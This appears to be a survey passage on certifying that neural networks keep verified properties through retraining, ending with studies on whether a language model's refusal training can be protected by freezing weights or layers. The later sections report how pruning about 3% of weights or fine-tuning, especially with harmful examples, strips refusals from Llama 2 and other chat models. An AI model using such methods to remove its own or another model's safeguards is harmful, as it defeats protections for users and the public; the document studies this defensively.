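IVAN checks every final case against the new weights, and together the cases cover the whole input set. A poor choice of cases can therefore waste time, but it can't produce a false proof. If IVAN can't prove a case for the new network, it splits that case further, preferring the ReLUs that were most useful when it verified the old network.

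Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on image networks and collision-avoidance networks with 300 to 9,508 neurons, again after rounding the weights. Proofs were 2.4 times faster on average for the image networks and 3.8 times faster for collision avoidance. The largest gain was on a proof whose time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7 because IVAN cut its tree from 345 nodes to 28. Most easy proofs gained little or became slightly slower. Coarser rounding also reduced the benefit. On one digit-recognition network, proofs were 4.4 times faster on average with 16-bit weights and 2.0 times faster with 8-bit weights.

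The researchers then randomly changed every weight by up to a set percentage. A figure below 1 means reusing the old proof took longer than starting from scratch.

| Network | Neurons | 2% change | 5% change | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 512 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Photographs, standard | 4,852 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
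| Photographs, wide | 6,244 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Photographs, deep | 6,756 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

With a 10% change to the weights, reuse was slower on four of the five networks because the old splits no longer suited the new weights. Ugare and colleagues argue that even the 2% change is larger overall than most practical updates, which tend to affect some layers more than others. That may be true of light fine-tuning, but they did not test a network trained on a new task.

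The guarantee that the old proof's cases will still be enough applies only when an update changes nothing but the last layer. Suppose the old proof showed that an output which must stay above zero is always at least 2, and that the signals entering the last layer never have a total length (the square root of the sum of their squares) above 50. The old cases then still work as long as the length of the weight change, measured the same way, is at most $2/50=0.04$.

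Proof transfer, an earlier method by three of the same researchers, reuses templates rather than trees from old proofs. It handles only certain changes to an image, such as altering a patch or a few pixels. It also uses faster verifiers that may fail to prove a true property.

### Training that stays within the old proof

IVAN checks an update after training. If the property has been lost, the developer has a counterexample but no usable network. In *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, Pham and Sun (2024) use the old proof to guide training.

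They attach a certificate to each proven property. It records a range for every unit in the network, calculated with a more precise relative of interval bound propagation. The ranges in each layer guarantee those in the next, and the ranges in the last layer guarantee the property. Anyone can check such a certificate one layer at a time without repeating the original proof. Retraining then works as follows:

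1. Sample a few inputs from each protected set, label them with the old network's answers and add them to the new training data.
2. While training, add a penalty whenever an input from a protected set pushes a unit outside its recorded range.
3. After each pass through the data, check whether the ranges still hold. If they don't, try to prove the property afresh.
4. If that fails, adjust the weights until the ranges hold again, a step that Pham and Sun call clipping. Where the property allows, widen the ranges first.

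The first step doesn't need the old training data, because the certificate says which inputs to sample and the old network supplies the labels.

One of their collision-avoidance networks went through all four steps. It has five inputs and selects the highest-scoring of five outputs, which are "no conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The proven property is that the network never selects "no conflict" for a certain set of inputs. The certificate showed that on those inputs the score for "no conflict" was at most 1.75 and the score for "weak right" was at least 2.04.

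Pham and Sun retrained the network on situations where "no conflict" is the right answer, and the property failed. They tried to restore it by changing each output's bias, a constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum. No bias could bring any of the five outputs back within its recorded range. For "weak right", for example, the bias had to be at least 1.34 to meet the lower limit and at most −0.05 to meet the upper one.

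But the property requires neither the upper limit on "weak right" nor the lower limit on "no conflict", since raising the first score or lowering the second only makes "no conflict" less likely to win. Raising the first limit from 2.39 to 4.77 allowed any bias for "weak right" between 1.34 and 2.34, and lowering the second limit allowed a suitable bias for "no conflict". The method set each bias to the middle of its range, and the property held again. Accuracy fell from 86.2% to 85.2%, which is not surprising, because a bias affects the score on every input, not just the protected ones.

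Pham and Sun tested the method on four kinds of network, with 139 to 4,582 neurons. For the digit and photograph networks, the property was that a chosen image keeps its label when its pixels change slightly. The update added five new classes to these networks. For the income network, trained on census data, the property was that changing a person's gender does not change the prediction. Each table cell gives the number of properties kept, then the accuracy after the update.

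| Networks | Proven properties | Ordinary retraining | Certified method | Replay of 20% of the old data | Certified method with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 42 | 37, 89.3% | 42, 89.4% | 42, 90.8% | 42, 90.7% |
| Digits | 25 | 0, 46.9% | 25, 74.7% | 23, 93.0% | 25, 93.2% |
| Photographs | 25 | 0, 37.0% | 25, 33.0% | 4, 46.8% | 25, 39.8% |
| Income | 10 | 10, 81.9% | 10, 82.6% | 10, 84.1% | 10, 84.1% |

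The certified method kept every property. On the photographs, when both methods had access to the same old data, it kept 25 properties and replay kept four, but its accuracy was seven points lower than replay's. On the other three networks, it lost almost no accuracy.

The first step, adding the sampled inputs to ordinary retraining, was enough to keep 101 of the 102 properties without the penalty or the clipping. Only one of the 45 networks needed clipping, so there is little evidence of how well clipping works when training does more damage. The check after training is still needed to find out which properties survived.

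### Keeping every proof while forgetting most digits

Another experiment by Pham and Sun shows how little a surviving proof may cover. They trained a network on the digits 0 and 1 and proved that 25 test images would keep their labels if their pixels changed slightly. They then retrained it four times, adding two new digits each time, and all 25 proofs survived. The table shows the final accuracy on each group of digits without replay.

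| Digits | When the network learned them | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | First, with proofs attached | 64.4% and 78.1% |
| 2 to 7 | In the next three rounds | 0% |
| 8 and 9 | Last | 95.2% and 96.9% |

The updated network satisfied every verified property, but it could no longer recognise any 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7. None of the proofs covered those six digits. For 0 and 1, the proofs covered only inputs very close to 25 images, and the network now got more than a third of the zeros wrong. Replaying a fifth of the old data raised accuracy to at least 74.8% on every digit.

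Pham and Sun suggest attaching new properties to each new task, which would have given the middle digits some protection. But as certificates accumulate, they constrain training more, and new data may contradict an old property. The developer then has to give up the property or train a new network. For broad abilities such as reading digits, a developer needs ordinary accuracy tests alongside the proofs.

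### The distance to language models

The collision-avoidance networks have about 13,000 weights each, and ReluDiff's largest digit network, with 4,096 neurons, has just under four million. The public language model that FlexOlmo builds on has seven billion, nearly 1,800 times as many as the digit network, and it is small by current standards. Faster computers alone will not make these proofs practical for a model that large, because the number of cases can double with each additional ReLU.

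ReluDiff, NeuroDiff, VeryDiff and IVAN also share REASSURE's limitation to piecewise linear networks. Language models are transformers, networks that multiply together values calculated from the input. Splitting on ReLUs doesn't make such a product linear, so the ranges stay loose however many cases the program considers. Pham and Sun's method allows a few other types of unit, but it depends on an existing verifier to produce the certificates, and they expect it to scale no better than that verifier. None of the experiments with these five tools included a transformer.

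Writing the specification may be even harder. "Another aircraft is within these distances and angles" translates directly into limits on a few numbers, but "every request for help with making a weapon" does not, because the same request can take countless forms that share no numerical range. A proof about slightly altered versions of one harmful prompt would be possible in principle, but it would cover very little of the real danger, just as the 25 images covered very little of the task of reading digits. These proofs are best suited to small networks with a few meaningful numerical inputs, such as a controller in a vehicle.

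## Certified limits on how far weights may move

The tools in the last section check one particular update, during or after training. To get a guarantee that also covers updates nobody has planned yet, a developer can look for a region of weight values in which every model meets the specification. As long as later training keeps the weights inside this certified region, the model still meets the specification, whatever the new data or training procedure.

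In the two-weight model from the first section, the output on the earlier input $(1, 1)$ is $w_1 + w_2$, which should be 2. Suppose the specification allows an error of up to 0.5. If both weights stay between 0.75 and 1.25, the output stays between 1.5 and 2.5, so every model in that square passes. The developer then trains on the new input $(1, 0)$, whose correct answer is 3. The first training step would move $w_1$ from 1 to 1.4, but the program clips it to 1.25, the edge of the square, and later steps cannot raise it further. The output on the earlier input is now 2.25, which is within the tolerance, but the output on the new input is 1.25, still far from 3.

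The weights $(3, -1)$ would solve both tasks, but they lie well outside the square. Any pair of weights whose sum is between 1.5 and 2.5 meets the specification, so the valid pairs form an infinite diagonal strip, and a square covers very little of it. Researchers mostly use boxes anyway, because a box gives each weight its own lower and upper limits, which a program can enforce by clipping each weight separately.

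### Boxes inside boxes

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) introduces InterContiNet, a continual learning method based on this idea. It applies interval bound propagation to ranges of weights instead of ranges of inputs. If a weight lies between 0.75 and 1.25 and its input is 2, their product lies between 1.5 and 2.5. Carrying such ranges through the network gives a lowest and highest possible score for each label. If the lowest score for the right label is higher than the highest score for every other label, all the models in the box classify that image correctly. The share of images that pass this check is a lower bound on the accuracy of every model in the box.

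For each new task, training works as follows:

1. Train the centre of each interval like an ordinary weight, but keep it inside the interval from the previous task.
2. Fix the centres and make each interval as wide as the previous one allows.
3. Narrow the intervals until the accuracy floor reaches a chosen share of the network's ordinary accuracy.

In one experiment, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task. If 95% of that accuracy must be preserved, the network can never fall below $0.95 \times 95.3\% \approx 90.5\%$ on that task, because every later box of allowed weights lies inside the first.

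This floor applies to the training images, as Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge, and new images may give a lower figure. The program also stops narrowing based on running averages over the last few batches, so a developer who wants a firm number should recalculate the floor on the full training set. The method excludes batch normalisation layers because nobody can predict how those layers' running averages will drift.

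The floor can be far below the accuracy the network keeps. With the share set at only 5%, accuracy on the first task stayed above 90% throughout. The table compares InterContiNet with other methods that store no old data. Each dataset has five tasks of two classes, and the figures are final average accuracy over all five.

| Test | Ordinary training | InterContiNet | Best other method | Trained on all data at once |
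|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, task given | 96.3% | 98.9% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Digits, odd or even | 64.6% | 77.8% | 84.4% | 99.0% |
| Digits, which of ten | 19.0% | 40.7% | 49.4% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, task given | 64.7% | 72.6% | 93.0% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10, two shared labels | 69.2% | 69.5% | 77.0% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-10, which of ten | 15.6% | 19.1% | 17.4% | 82.7% |

InterContiNet's narrow win in the last row means little, because a network that perfectly recognised one task's two classes and nothing else would score 20%. Its best result came when the system was given the task's identity. In that setting, each task had its own output layer, whose weights were not confined to any interval.

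### Intervals around a smaller set of numbers

InterContiNet needs a million intervals for a network with a million weights. Krukowski, Bielawska and colleagues (2024) argue in *HINT* that this makes it hard to train. They use a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. Its input is an embedding, a short list of numbers that represents one task. HINT puts an interval around each number in the embedding and passes these intervals through the hypernetwork to get an interval for every weight in the second network. If the embedding intervals for all the tasks overlap, the developer can pick a point in the overlap, generate a single network from it and discard the hypernetwork.

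Krukowski and colleagues report significantly better results than InterContiNet's and say that HINT keeps the guarantee against forgetting. However, training on later tasks continues to change the hypernetwork itself. Suppose the hypernetwork computes a weight by multiplying the embedding by 1, and an old task's embedding lies between 0.9 and 1.1, so the weight does too. If later training changes the multiplier to 1.2, the same range of embeddings gives weights between 1.08 and 1.32, most of them outside the certified range.

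HINT discourages such changes by adding a penalty to the training loss when the hypernetwork's output moves at either end or in the middle of an old interval. The penalty makes large movements less likely but cannot rule them out, so *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) leaves HINT out of its comparisons. A developer could recover a firm guarantee by storing each task's weight intervals when they are certified, then checking that the final network's weights lie inside all of them. This check needs none of the old data.

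### Looking for the largest safe region

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues begin with a definition of a safe way to update. Let $\theta$ be the current weights and $u$ the change that an update makes to them. Let $\phi$ be 1 when the model gets a case wrong and 0 when it gets it right. An update procedure is δ-safe if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\theta+u,\,x,\,y)\big]\le\delta$$

for every $u$ that the procedure could produce from any new dataset, including one chosen by an attacker. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all the inputs $x$ and correct answers $y$ that the earlier task might supply. With $\delta = 0.1$, the updated model must keep at least 90% accuracy on the earlier task.

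This is the "average performance" reading of "unchanged", so it allows negative flips. A procedure that never changes the weights is δ-safe as long as the current model meets the limit.

To allow some learning, the researchers look for a locally invariant domain, a connected region of weights that contains $\theta$ and in which every model has an average error of at most $\delta$. They want the largest one because widening a region can only add to the models available for the next task. Finding the largest region is intractable when it can take any shape, so they search among boxes and use interval bound propagation to compute an upper bound on the worst error in each box.

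The search has to balance the size of the box $T$ against the limit on errors. It does so with a single formula:

$$L = \text{size}(T)+\lambda\,\big(\delta-\hat\phi(T)\big)$$

Here $\hat\phi(T)$ is the calculated limit on the average error in the box, and $\lambda$ acts as a price on errors. The program alternates between two steps. It raises the price if the box breaks the limit and lowers it if there is room to spare, and then it widens or narrows the intervals to increase $L$ at the new price. Mathematicians call this a primal-dual method. (The update rules printed in the paper have the opposite signs, which suit the negative of this formula.)

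In the two-weight model, suppose $w_1$ may move by up to $a$ in either direction and $w_2$ by up to $b$. The output on the earlier input can then move by up to $a+b$, which must not exceed 0.5. If the size is the logarithm of $a$ times $b$, the formula becomes

$$L=\ln a+\ln b+\lambda\,(0.5-a-b)$$

The method converges to $a=b=0.25$ and $\lambda=4$. At that point, widening either interval slightly would add 4 units of size per unit of width and increase the penalty by the same amount. The result is the square from the start of this section.

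Accuracy is awkward to use in such a search because it changes in jumps and gives no gradient, so the program uses the probability that the network assigns to the right answer instead. After the search, it calculates the certificate from true accuracy, so the substitution affects the size of the box but not whether the final figure is correct.

Later training can use any algorithm, provided that the program clips every weight to its interval. Clipping after each step, as in the two-weight example, lets training make the best use of the room left within the intervals.

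### A large region can be large in the wrong directions

In one search by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that allowed the best accuracy on the next task had appeared early. Later steps mostly widened the intervals of weights that had little effect on the output, while the influential weights stayed nearly fixed. The researchers therefore save boxes periodically during the search and certify each one. During later training, they use either the saved box nearest to the proposed weights or the one that gives the lowest loss on the current batch.

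They also tried using a small sample of data from the next task, which they call a look-ahead buffer. The program uses this sample to estimate which weights matter most for that task, then freezes the others and uses the whole error allowance for those weights. In the two-weight model, the output for the new input $(1, 0)$ doesn't depend on $w_2$. Freezing $w_2$ lets $w_1$ move by 0.5 instead of 0.25, so the new output can reach 1.5 rather than 1.25.

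The effect was much larger on handwritten digits. The network learned two digits, then two more, and had to choose among all the digits it had been trained on. Without such guidance, its average accuracy on the second pair was 20%.

| Share of weights frozen, chosen with look-ahead data | Accuracy on the second task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 37% |
| 70% | 53% |
| 82.5% | 73% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 95% | 7% |

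These figures are averages over 15 runs using one measure of a weight's importance. Accuracy with a second measure also peaked at 73%. The standard deviation between runs was 18 points at the peak. The method is also sensitive to the share of weights it freezes, which a developer would have to choose before knowing how well the next task will go. When the program calculated importance from the old task's data alone, accuracy never exceeded 39%.

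Using look-ahead data weakens the claim that the guarantee can be given before anyone knows the update. The limit on old errors still holds for any update, but good performance on the second task depends on the developer knowing roughly what that task will be. A developer can realistically know this for planned changes, such as adding a language next year.

### Which data may certify a region

A certificate calculated from a finite sample needs a margin for sampling error before it applies to new cases. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues calculate this margin with Hoeffding's bound. With 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.2 percentage points, so a box's accuracy floor of 90% on the sample becomes 88.8% on new cases. With 1,000 cases, the margin is 3.9 points.

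A single allowance for sampling error covers every model in a fixed box. Each case either passes or fails the interval check for that box, so the share that passes is an ordinary average. Every model in the box gets at least that share right, so the figure holds wherever in the box later training ends.

This reasoning requires cases that nobody used to choose the box, and the paper calls for cases held out during training. But its main algorithm uses the same dataset to train the model and then to search for the box, and the formula for the final certificate averages over those samples again. As printed, the procedure doesn't meet the paper's own condition. Its certificates hold for the samples used, but they may be too optimistic about new cases because the search fitted every interval to those samples.

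If data are plentiful, the developer can fix this by training the model on one set of cases, searching for a box with a second and certifying the box with a third. If the search saves several boxes, the allowance must also be larger, because one of them may look good by luck. In the photograph experiments, the search saved a box every two steps for 200 steps. Covering all 100 boxes at once with 10,000 cases would require raising the allowance from 1.2 points to 1.9.

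### What the experiments certified

The same framework covers all the experiments, but the part of the model that could change differed greatly between them.

| Experiment | Later tasks | Weights that later training could change |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Four more pairs of digits | All the weights of a small network with two convolutional layers and an output layer |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Four more pairs of classes | The final layer of ResNet-18 |
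| Hate speech | One of five other datasets | One linear layer on frozen embeddings |
| Sentiment of reviews | Reviews in other languages | One linear layer on frozen embeddings |

When the network had to choose among all the digits, the method was competitive with others that store no old data. Accuracy fell for every method as tasks accumulated. Training with certification on two tasks took 43 seconds on average, compared with 16 for ordinary training and 70 for InterContiNet.

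For the photographs, the researchers trained all of ResNet-18 on the first task and only its final layer on later ones. (An appendix describes the trainable part as a small multi-layer classifier on top of ResNet-18's output.) Because the other layers stayed fixed after the first task, the experiment doesn't show that a region covering all of ResNet-18 would allow any further learning.

The language experiments used commercial and public embedding models, which turn a piece of text into a fixed-length list of numbers. The researchers trained a linear layer to detect hate speech from these numbers, certified a box around the layer's weights, and then retrained the layer within that box on another dataset. Accuracy on the new data was sometimes slightly lower than without the limits and sometimes as good or better, while the guaranteed minimum accuracy on the old task stayed high enough to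 be useful. A team that runs a similar content filter could use this result directly.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe these tests as the first evidence that formal guarantees of this kind work in real systems based on language models. That description is fair for the linear layer, but the tests did not change any weights inside a language model. If the supplier of the embeddings retrained its model, the linear layer would receive different numbers for the same text and the certificate would no longer apply. The experiments also do not show whether a useful region exists when training changes the language model itself.

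### Why depth leaves little room

Suppose an input passes through ten weights in a row, each equal to 1. If each weight may vary by 10%, the network can scale the input by anything from $0.9^{10}\approx 0.35$ to $1.1^{10}\approx 2.59$. To keep the output within about 10% of its old value, each weight may vary by only about 1%. These limits are exact for a simple chain, so a better calculation would not tighten them.

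Width has a similar effect. If a unit adds up 1,000 inputs of size 1 and each weight may move by 0.01, the total can move by as much as 10. Changes with random signs would mostly cancel and typically move the total by about 0.3, but a guarantee has to cover the case where every change moves the total in the same direction.

The calculation can also set the accuracy floor too low, because it finds the worst weights for each case separately. Suppose a model is right when its score is positive, and one weight $v$ between −0.6 and 0.6 gives two cases the scores $0.5+v$ and $0.5-v$. Each case fails for some value of $v$, so the calculated floor is 0%. But the two scores always add up to 1, so at least one is positive and the true floor is 50%.

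An error in an early layer passes through every later layer and can grow at each one. The search therefore gives early weights very narrow intervals and gives the last layers most of the room to change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that this may effectively freeze the early layers of a deep network. The result would then be roughly the same as in the photograph experiment, where only the final layer could learn, but would take a lot of calculation to reach. The researchers also report that InterContiNet needed learning rates from $10^{-20}$ to 1,000 across different settings, which they attribute to loose interval bounds.

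*The Geometry of Forgetting*, by Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, describes an ellipsoid of safe updates, a different shape that could leave more room. The paper estimates the damage that an update $d$ does to a model's safety behaviour as $\tfrac12 d^{\top}Fd$, where the matrix $F$ measures how strongly each combination of weight changes affects that behaviour. In the two-weight model, raising $w_1$ and lowering $w_2$ by the same amount has no effect on the earlier output, so the ellipsoid would stretch along the diagonal strip and include $(3, -1)$, which solves both tasks.

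But the formula is a second-order approximation, so it is accurate only for small changes. In the chain of ten weights, raising each weight by 10% multiplies the output by 2.59, and a second-order approximation gives 2.45. Raising each by 30% multiplies the output by 13.8, while the approximation gives 8.05. Such an ellipsoid can suggest promising directions for training, but a developer can't treat it as a certified region.

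### Agents that must avoid certain actions

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, apply certified boxes to agents that learn from rewards. The agent's policy is a network that scores each possible action in the current state. A greedy policy always takes the action with the highest score. The developer supplies a rule that labels an action unsafe if it has any chance of leading straight to an unsafe state, such as a hole in the ice. SafeAdapt then works as follows:

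1. List every state in which at least one action is unsafe, together with its safe actions.
2. Find a large box around the current weights in which every policy takes a safe action in every listed state.
3. Train on the new task, clipping the weights to the box after each update.

To find the box, the program converts the scores into probabilities and adds up those of the safe actions. A total above one half is not enough. With three safe actions at 0.2 each and one unsafe action at 0.4, the total is 0.6, but the greedy policy takes the unsafe action. Anisimov and colleagues prove that with $M$ safe actions the total must exceed

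$$\frac{M}{M+1}$$

to guarantee a safe choice. With three safe actions the threshold is 0.75. The unsafe actions then share less than 0.25, while at least one safe action must have more than 0.25. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the search may reject some safe policies.

Unlike the certificates for image classifiers, this guarantee needs no allowance for chance, because the list covers every state where the agent could make an unsafe choice. It depends on the following assumptions:

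- The states and actions are finite in number, and the labels are correct for all of them.
- Every listed state has at least one safe action.
- The original policy already passes the probability test in every listed state.
- The deployed agent always takes its highest-scoring action.

The second assumption could fail on slippery ice, where an agent next to a hole might slide into it whichever way it steps. To meet the third, the researchers gave the original policies extra safety training before certifying them, and this training is itself an update, as pruning is in PackNet.

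The experiments tested SafeAdapt on two small grid games. In Frozen Lake, the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole, and the new task moves the holes. In Poisoned Apple, it must collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones, and the new task moves the apples. The comparison includes elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old task. Reported results are averages over ten runs.

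| Game and method | Listed states with a safe choice, old task | Safe episodes, old task | Score on old task | Score on new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, ordinary retraining | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, ordinary retraining | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
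| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

In Frozen Lake, the policy chose a wrong action in only 12% of the listed states after ordinary retraining, but nine out of ten episodes on the old map ended in a hole. A policy that is safe in most states can still fail in nearly every episode if it makes a single mistake on its usual route.

The Poisoned Apple results show how narrow the guarantee is. The agent scored 1.96 on the old task before the update and 0.91 afterwards, both with SafeAdapt and with ordinary retraining. SafeAdapt kept the agent safe but did not preserve its score. The certificate covers only the avoidance of poisoned apples, so an agent that walked back and forth on empty squares would also pass.

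Larger maps left slightly less room for learning. On an eight-by-eight version of Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt kept every choice in the listed states safe, but its success rate on the new map was 88%, compared with 100% for the other two methods.

A developer who has a complete list of unsafe actions could instead have the software check each action while the agent runs and block the unsafe ones, leaving training free to change any weight. Anisimov and colleagues argue that such a filter can hide that the policy no longer behaves safely on its own, and that safety then depends on the filter working. The filter also needs information about which map the agent is on. But it would restrict learning less, so the case for SafeAdapt is strongest where the developer can't rely on a separate check during operation.

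In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment* (ICML 2026), Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli describe CertAlign, a related method that protects more than the avoidance of listed actions. It confines training to a region where every policy provably keeps its behaviour on the old task. They tested it in Frozen Lake and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft. They report that it was the only method to preserve the old behaviour both provably and in practice while still letting the agent learn something new.

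Guarantees are harder to obtain in Lunar Lander because the craft's position and speed vary continuously. No finite list can contain every state, so SafeAdapt's argument doesn't apply. A guarantee must either cover ranges of states, as the proofs in the last section do, or cover only a chosen set of states, with a statistical allowance for the rest.

### When the regions stop overlapping

A developer who wants to protect several tasks has to keep the weights inside every task's region at once. Finding the overlap of regions with arbitrary shapes is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The overlap of boxes is easy to find because, for each weight, it runs from the highest lower limit to the lowest upper limit. But the overlap can only shrink as more tasks are added.

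| Task | Certified interval for one weight | Overlap so far |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.75 to 1.25 |
| Second | 1.10 to 1.60 | 1.10 to 1.25 |
| Third | 1.20 to 1.50 | 1.20 to 1.25 |

After three tasks, the weight has a tenth of its original range. InterContiNet can shrink the range even faster, because each new interval must extend equally far on both sides of its centre. If the old interval runs from 0.75 to 1.25 and training moves the centre from 1 to 1.2, the new interval can run only from 1.15 to 1.25.

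If training obeys the limits, the current weights always lie inside the overlap, so it never disappears. But the weights may not be able to move far enough within it to learn the next task. In the two-weight model, the new output stopped at 1.25 when it should have been 3. If the developer also wanted to guarantee the new task to within 0.5, there would be no region to certify, because the current model doesn't meet that specification.

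Wołczyk and colleagues tested how quickly this happens by training InterContiNet on 20 tasks from CIFAR-100. It was still learning new tasks at the end, and it performed about as well as methods that use soft penalties on weight changes. But the system was given the task identity, and each task had its own output layer, which the limits didn't cover. A method that penalises changes in the network's outputs instead of its weights did much better on the same tasks, though without a guarantee. In a separate test on pictures of clothing, requiring a higher minimum accuracy made the regions shrink faster. SafeAdapt's experiments involved a single update each, so they don't show how far an agent's weights could still move after several.

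Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues store samples from earlier tasks. When learning stalls, they use these samples to search for a new box around the current weights that satisfies all the tasks together. The new box can extend beyond the old overlap because the program checks the old tasks directly instead of relying on their old boxes. With a large store of samples, this method beat an established replay method on the hardest digit test.

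However, the new guarantee is limited by the stored samples. The search draws 200 from each task, so Hoeffding's bound at 95% confidence requires an allowance of 8.7 points for sampling error, even if the program never trained on those samples. A developer who had to delete the old data can't recalculate the box, and must either accept a lower floor on some earlier task or put the new task in separate weights.

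## Whether a language model's safety training can be isolated

Putting a new task in separate weights protects an old task that has weights of its own. But safety training, the fine-tuning that teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, adjusts the same weights that the model uses to read, reason and write. Adding new weights also protects old behaviour only when the system can switch the new weights off, as it can with an adapter. The model must still refuse harmful requests while those weights are in use. For example, people may ask for dangerous chemistry while an adapter for chemistry homework is on.

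A developer might still be able to isolate safety training if refusals depended on a small, identifiable part of the model. The developer could then freeze that part and train the rest. Researchers have looked for it among individual weights, whole layers and directions of change.

### Weights that refusals depend on

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), Wei, Huang and colleagues studied two sizes of Llama 2 Chat, a public language model. They estimated how much each weight matters for refusing harmful requests and, separately, for following ordinary instructions, then picked out the weights that matter for refusals but not for ordinary instructions.

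The weights that mattered for refusals but not for ordinary tasks made up about 3% of the model. Without them, the smaller version answered over 90% of harmful requests, up from none, while its average accuracy on six general tests fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. Removing the weights most important for refusals, whether or not ordinary tasks also used them, lowered general accuracy to about 35%. Many of the weights behind refusals are therefore also used for ordinary tasks.

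The experiment shows that refusals depend on these weights, but freezing them doesn't necessarily preserve the refusals. Wei and colleagues tested this by training the smaller model on harmless instructions with the weights most important for refusals frozen. After 100 examples, the model answered 94% of harmful requests with nothing frozen and 89% with two thirds of all its weights frozen. Freezing helped noticeably only when training was very brief. After ten examples, it reduced the share of harmful requests the model answered from 53% to 23%.

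The test counted any reply without a typical refusal phrase as an answer, so some of the replies it counted may have been useless. But this limitation affects every row of the comparison, and it can't explain why freezing so much of the model made so little difference.

### Freezing whole layers

Freezing entire layers has worked better. In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) examined four chat models. They placed every question inside the same template, so the last token and its signal entering the first layer were the same for every question. As that signal passes through the layers, it picks up information about the question.

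The researchers measured how far apart the signals were for pairs of harmless questions and for mixed pairs of one harmless and one malicious question. In the early layers, the distance was about the same for both kinds of pair. In the middle layers, the mixed pairs moved further apart, and then the gap levelled off. The pre-trained versions of three of the models, before safety training, showed no such gap.

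To find the edges of this region, Li and colleagues slightly strengthened or weakened different groups of consecutive layers and counted how often each model then refused harmless questions that sounded dangerous. In Llama 2 Chat, strengthening layers 6 to 14 had the largest effect, raising these mistaken refusals from 169 to 297 out of 721.

They then trained each model on ordinary financial and general conversations. In one version they froze the middle layers, and in another they froze the same proportion of the model's weights, but scattered and chosen by Wei and colleagues' method. The table gives the share of 520 harmful requests that each model answered.

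| Model | Before training | Nothing frozen | Scattered weights frozen | Middle layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.8% | 44.4% | 43.7% | 9.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.4% | 10.6% | 12.7% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 2B | 3.3% | 18.3% | 17.7% | 5.6% |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.8% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 7.1% |

Freezing scattered weights hardly helped in either paper. Li and colleagues suggest that those weights may have more to do with understanding language than with safety. A simpler possible explanation is that training can still change a unit's output through its unfrozen weights. If a unit computes $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and only the 0.9 is frozen, training can change the 0.1 to −0.9, and the output on the input $(1, 1)$ then falls from 1 to 0. Freezing a whole layer prevents this, because the layer then always gives the same output for the same input.

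Freezing other runs of layers didn't protect the refusals, so the choice of layers matters. Freezing the middle layers had little effect on ordinary performance. Llama 3 scored 65.4% on a general knowledge test with those layers frozen and 64.9% with all layers trained.

Even so, the old safety results no longer held for the updated models. Phi-3 answered four of the 520 requests before the update and 37 afterwards. The protection was much weaker when the training data contained harmful examples. With one such example for every five ordinary ones, Llama 2 answered 68% of the requests when its middle layers were frozen and 94% when all its weights were trained.

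The percentages can be compared fairly only within each paper, because the two papers used different data, training settings and prompt formats. With no weights frozen, training on harmless data raised Llama 2's answer rate to 94% in one paper and only 10.6% in the other.

### Why a frozen safeguard can stop working

Freezing only the middle layers lets the other layers change, which breaks the rule that nothing an old output depends on may change. Suppose the early layers produce a signal $s$ for how harmful a request seems. A frozen middle layer turns it into $\mathrm{ReLU}(2s-1)$, and the later layers double the result to get a refusal score. The model refuses if the score is above 1.

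| What training changed | Signal $s$ | Frozen layer's output | Refusal score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.6 | Refuses |
| Early layers now give a weaker signal | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Answers |
| Later layers no longer double the result | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Answers |

The frozen layer does the same calculation in all three rows. Training can also leave this chain unchanged and strengthen the tendency to answer, so that a score of 1.6 is no longer enough for a refusal. This is easy in language models because each layer adds its output to a running total, and information can bypass a frozen layer's calculations. Wei and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning builds new routes around the old safeguards, but they didn't test this.

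Completely isolating safety training would require freezing everything between the prompt and the refusal, which is nearly the whole model. The middle-layer results are better understood as a useful reduction in damage than as isolation.

### Directions that serve safety and everything else

Safety might instead depend on certain directions of change, each a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across many weights. A developer could then let updates change the model in every other direction. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether such directions affect only safety, using five models from the Llama and Qwen families (*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*).

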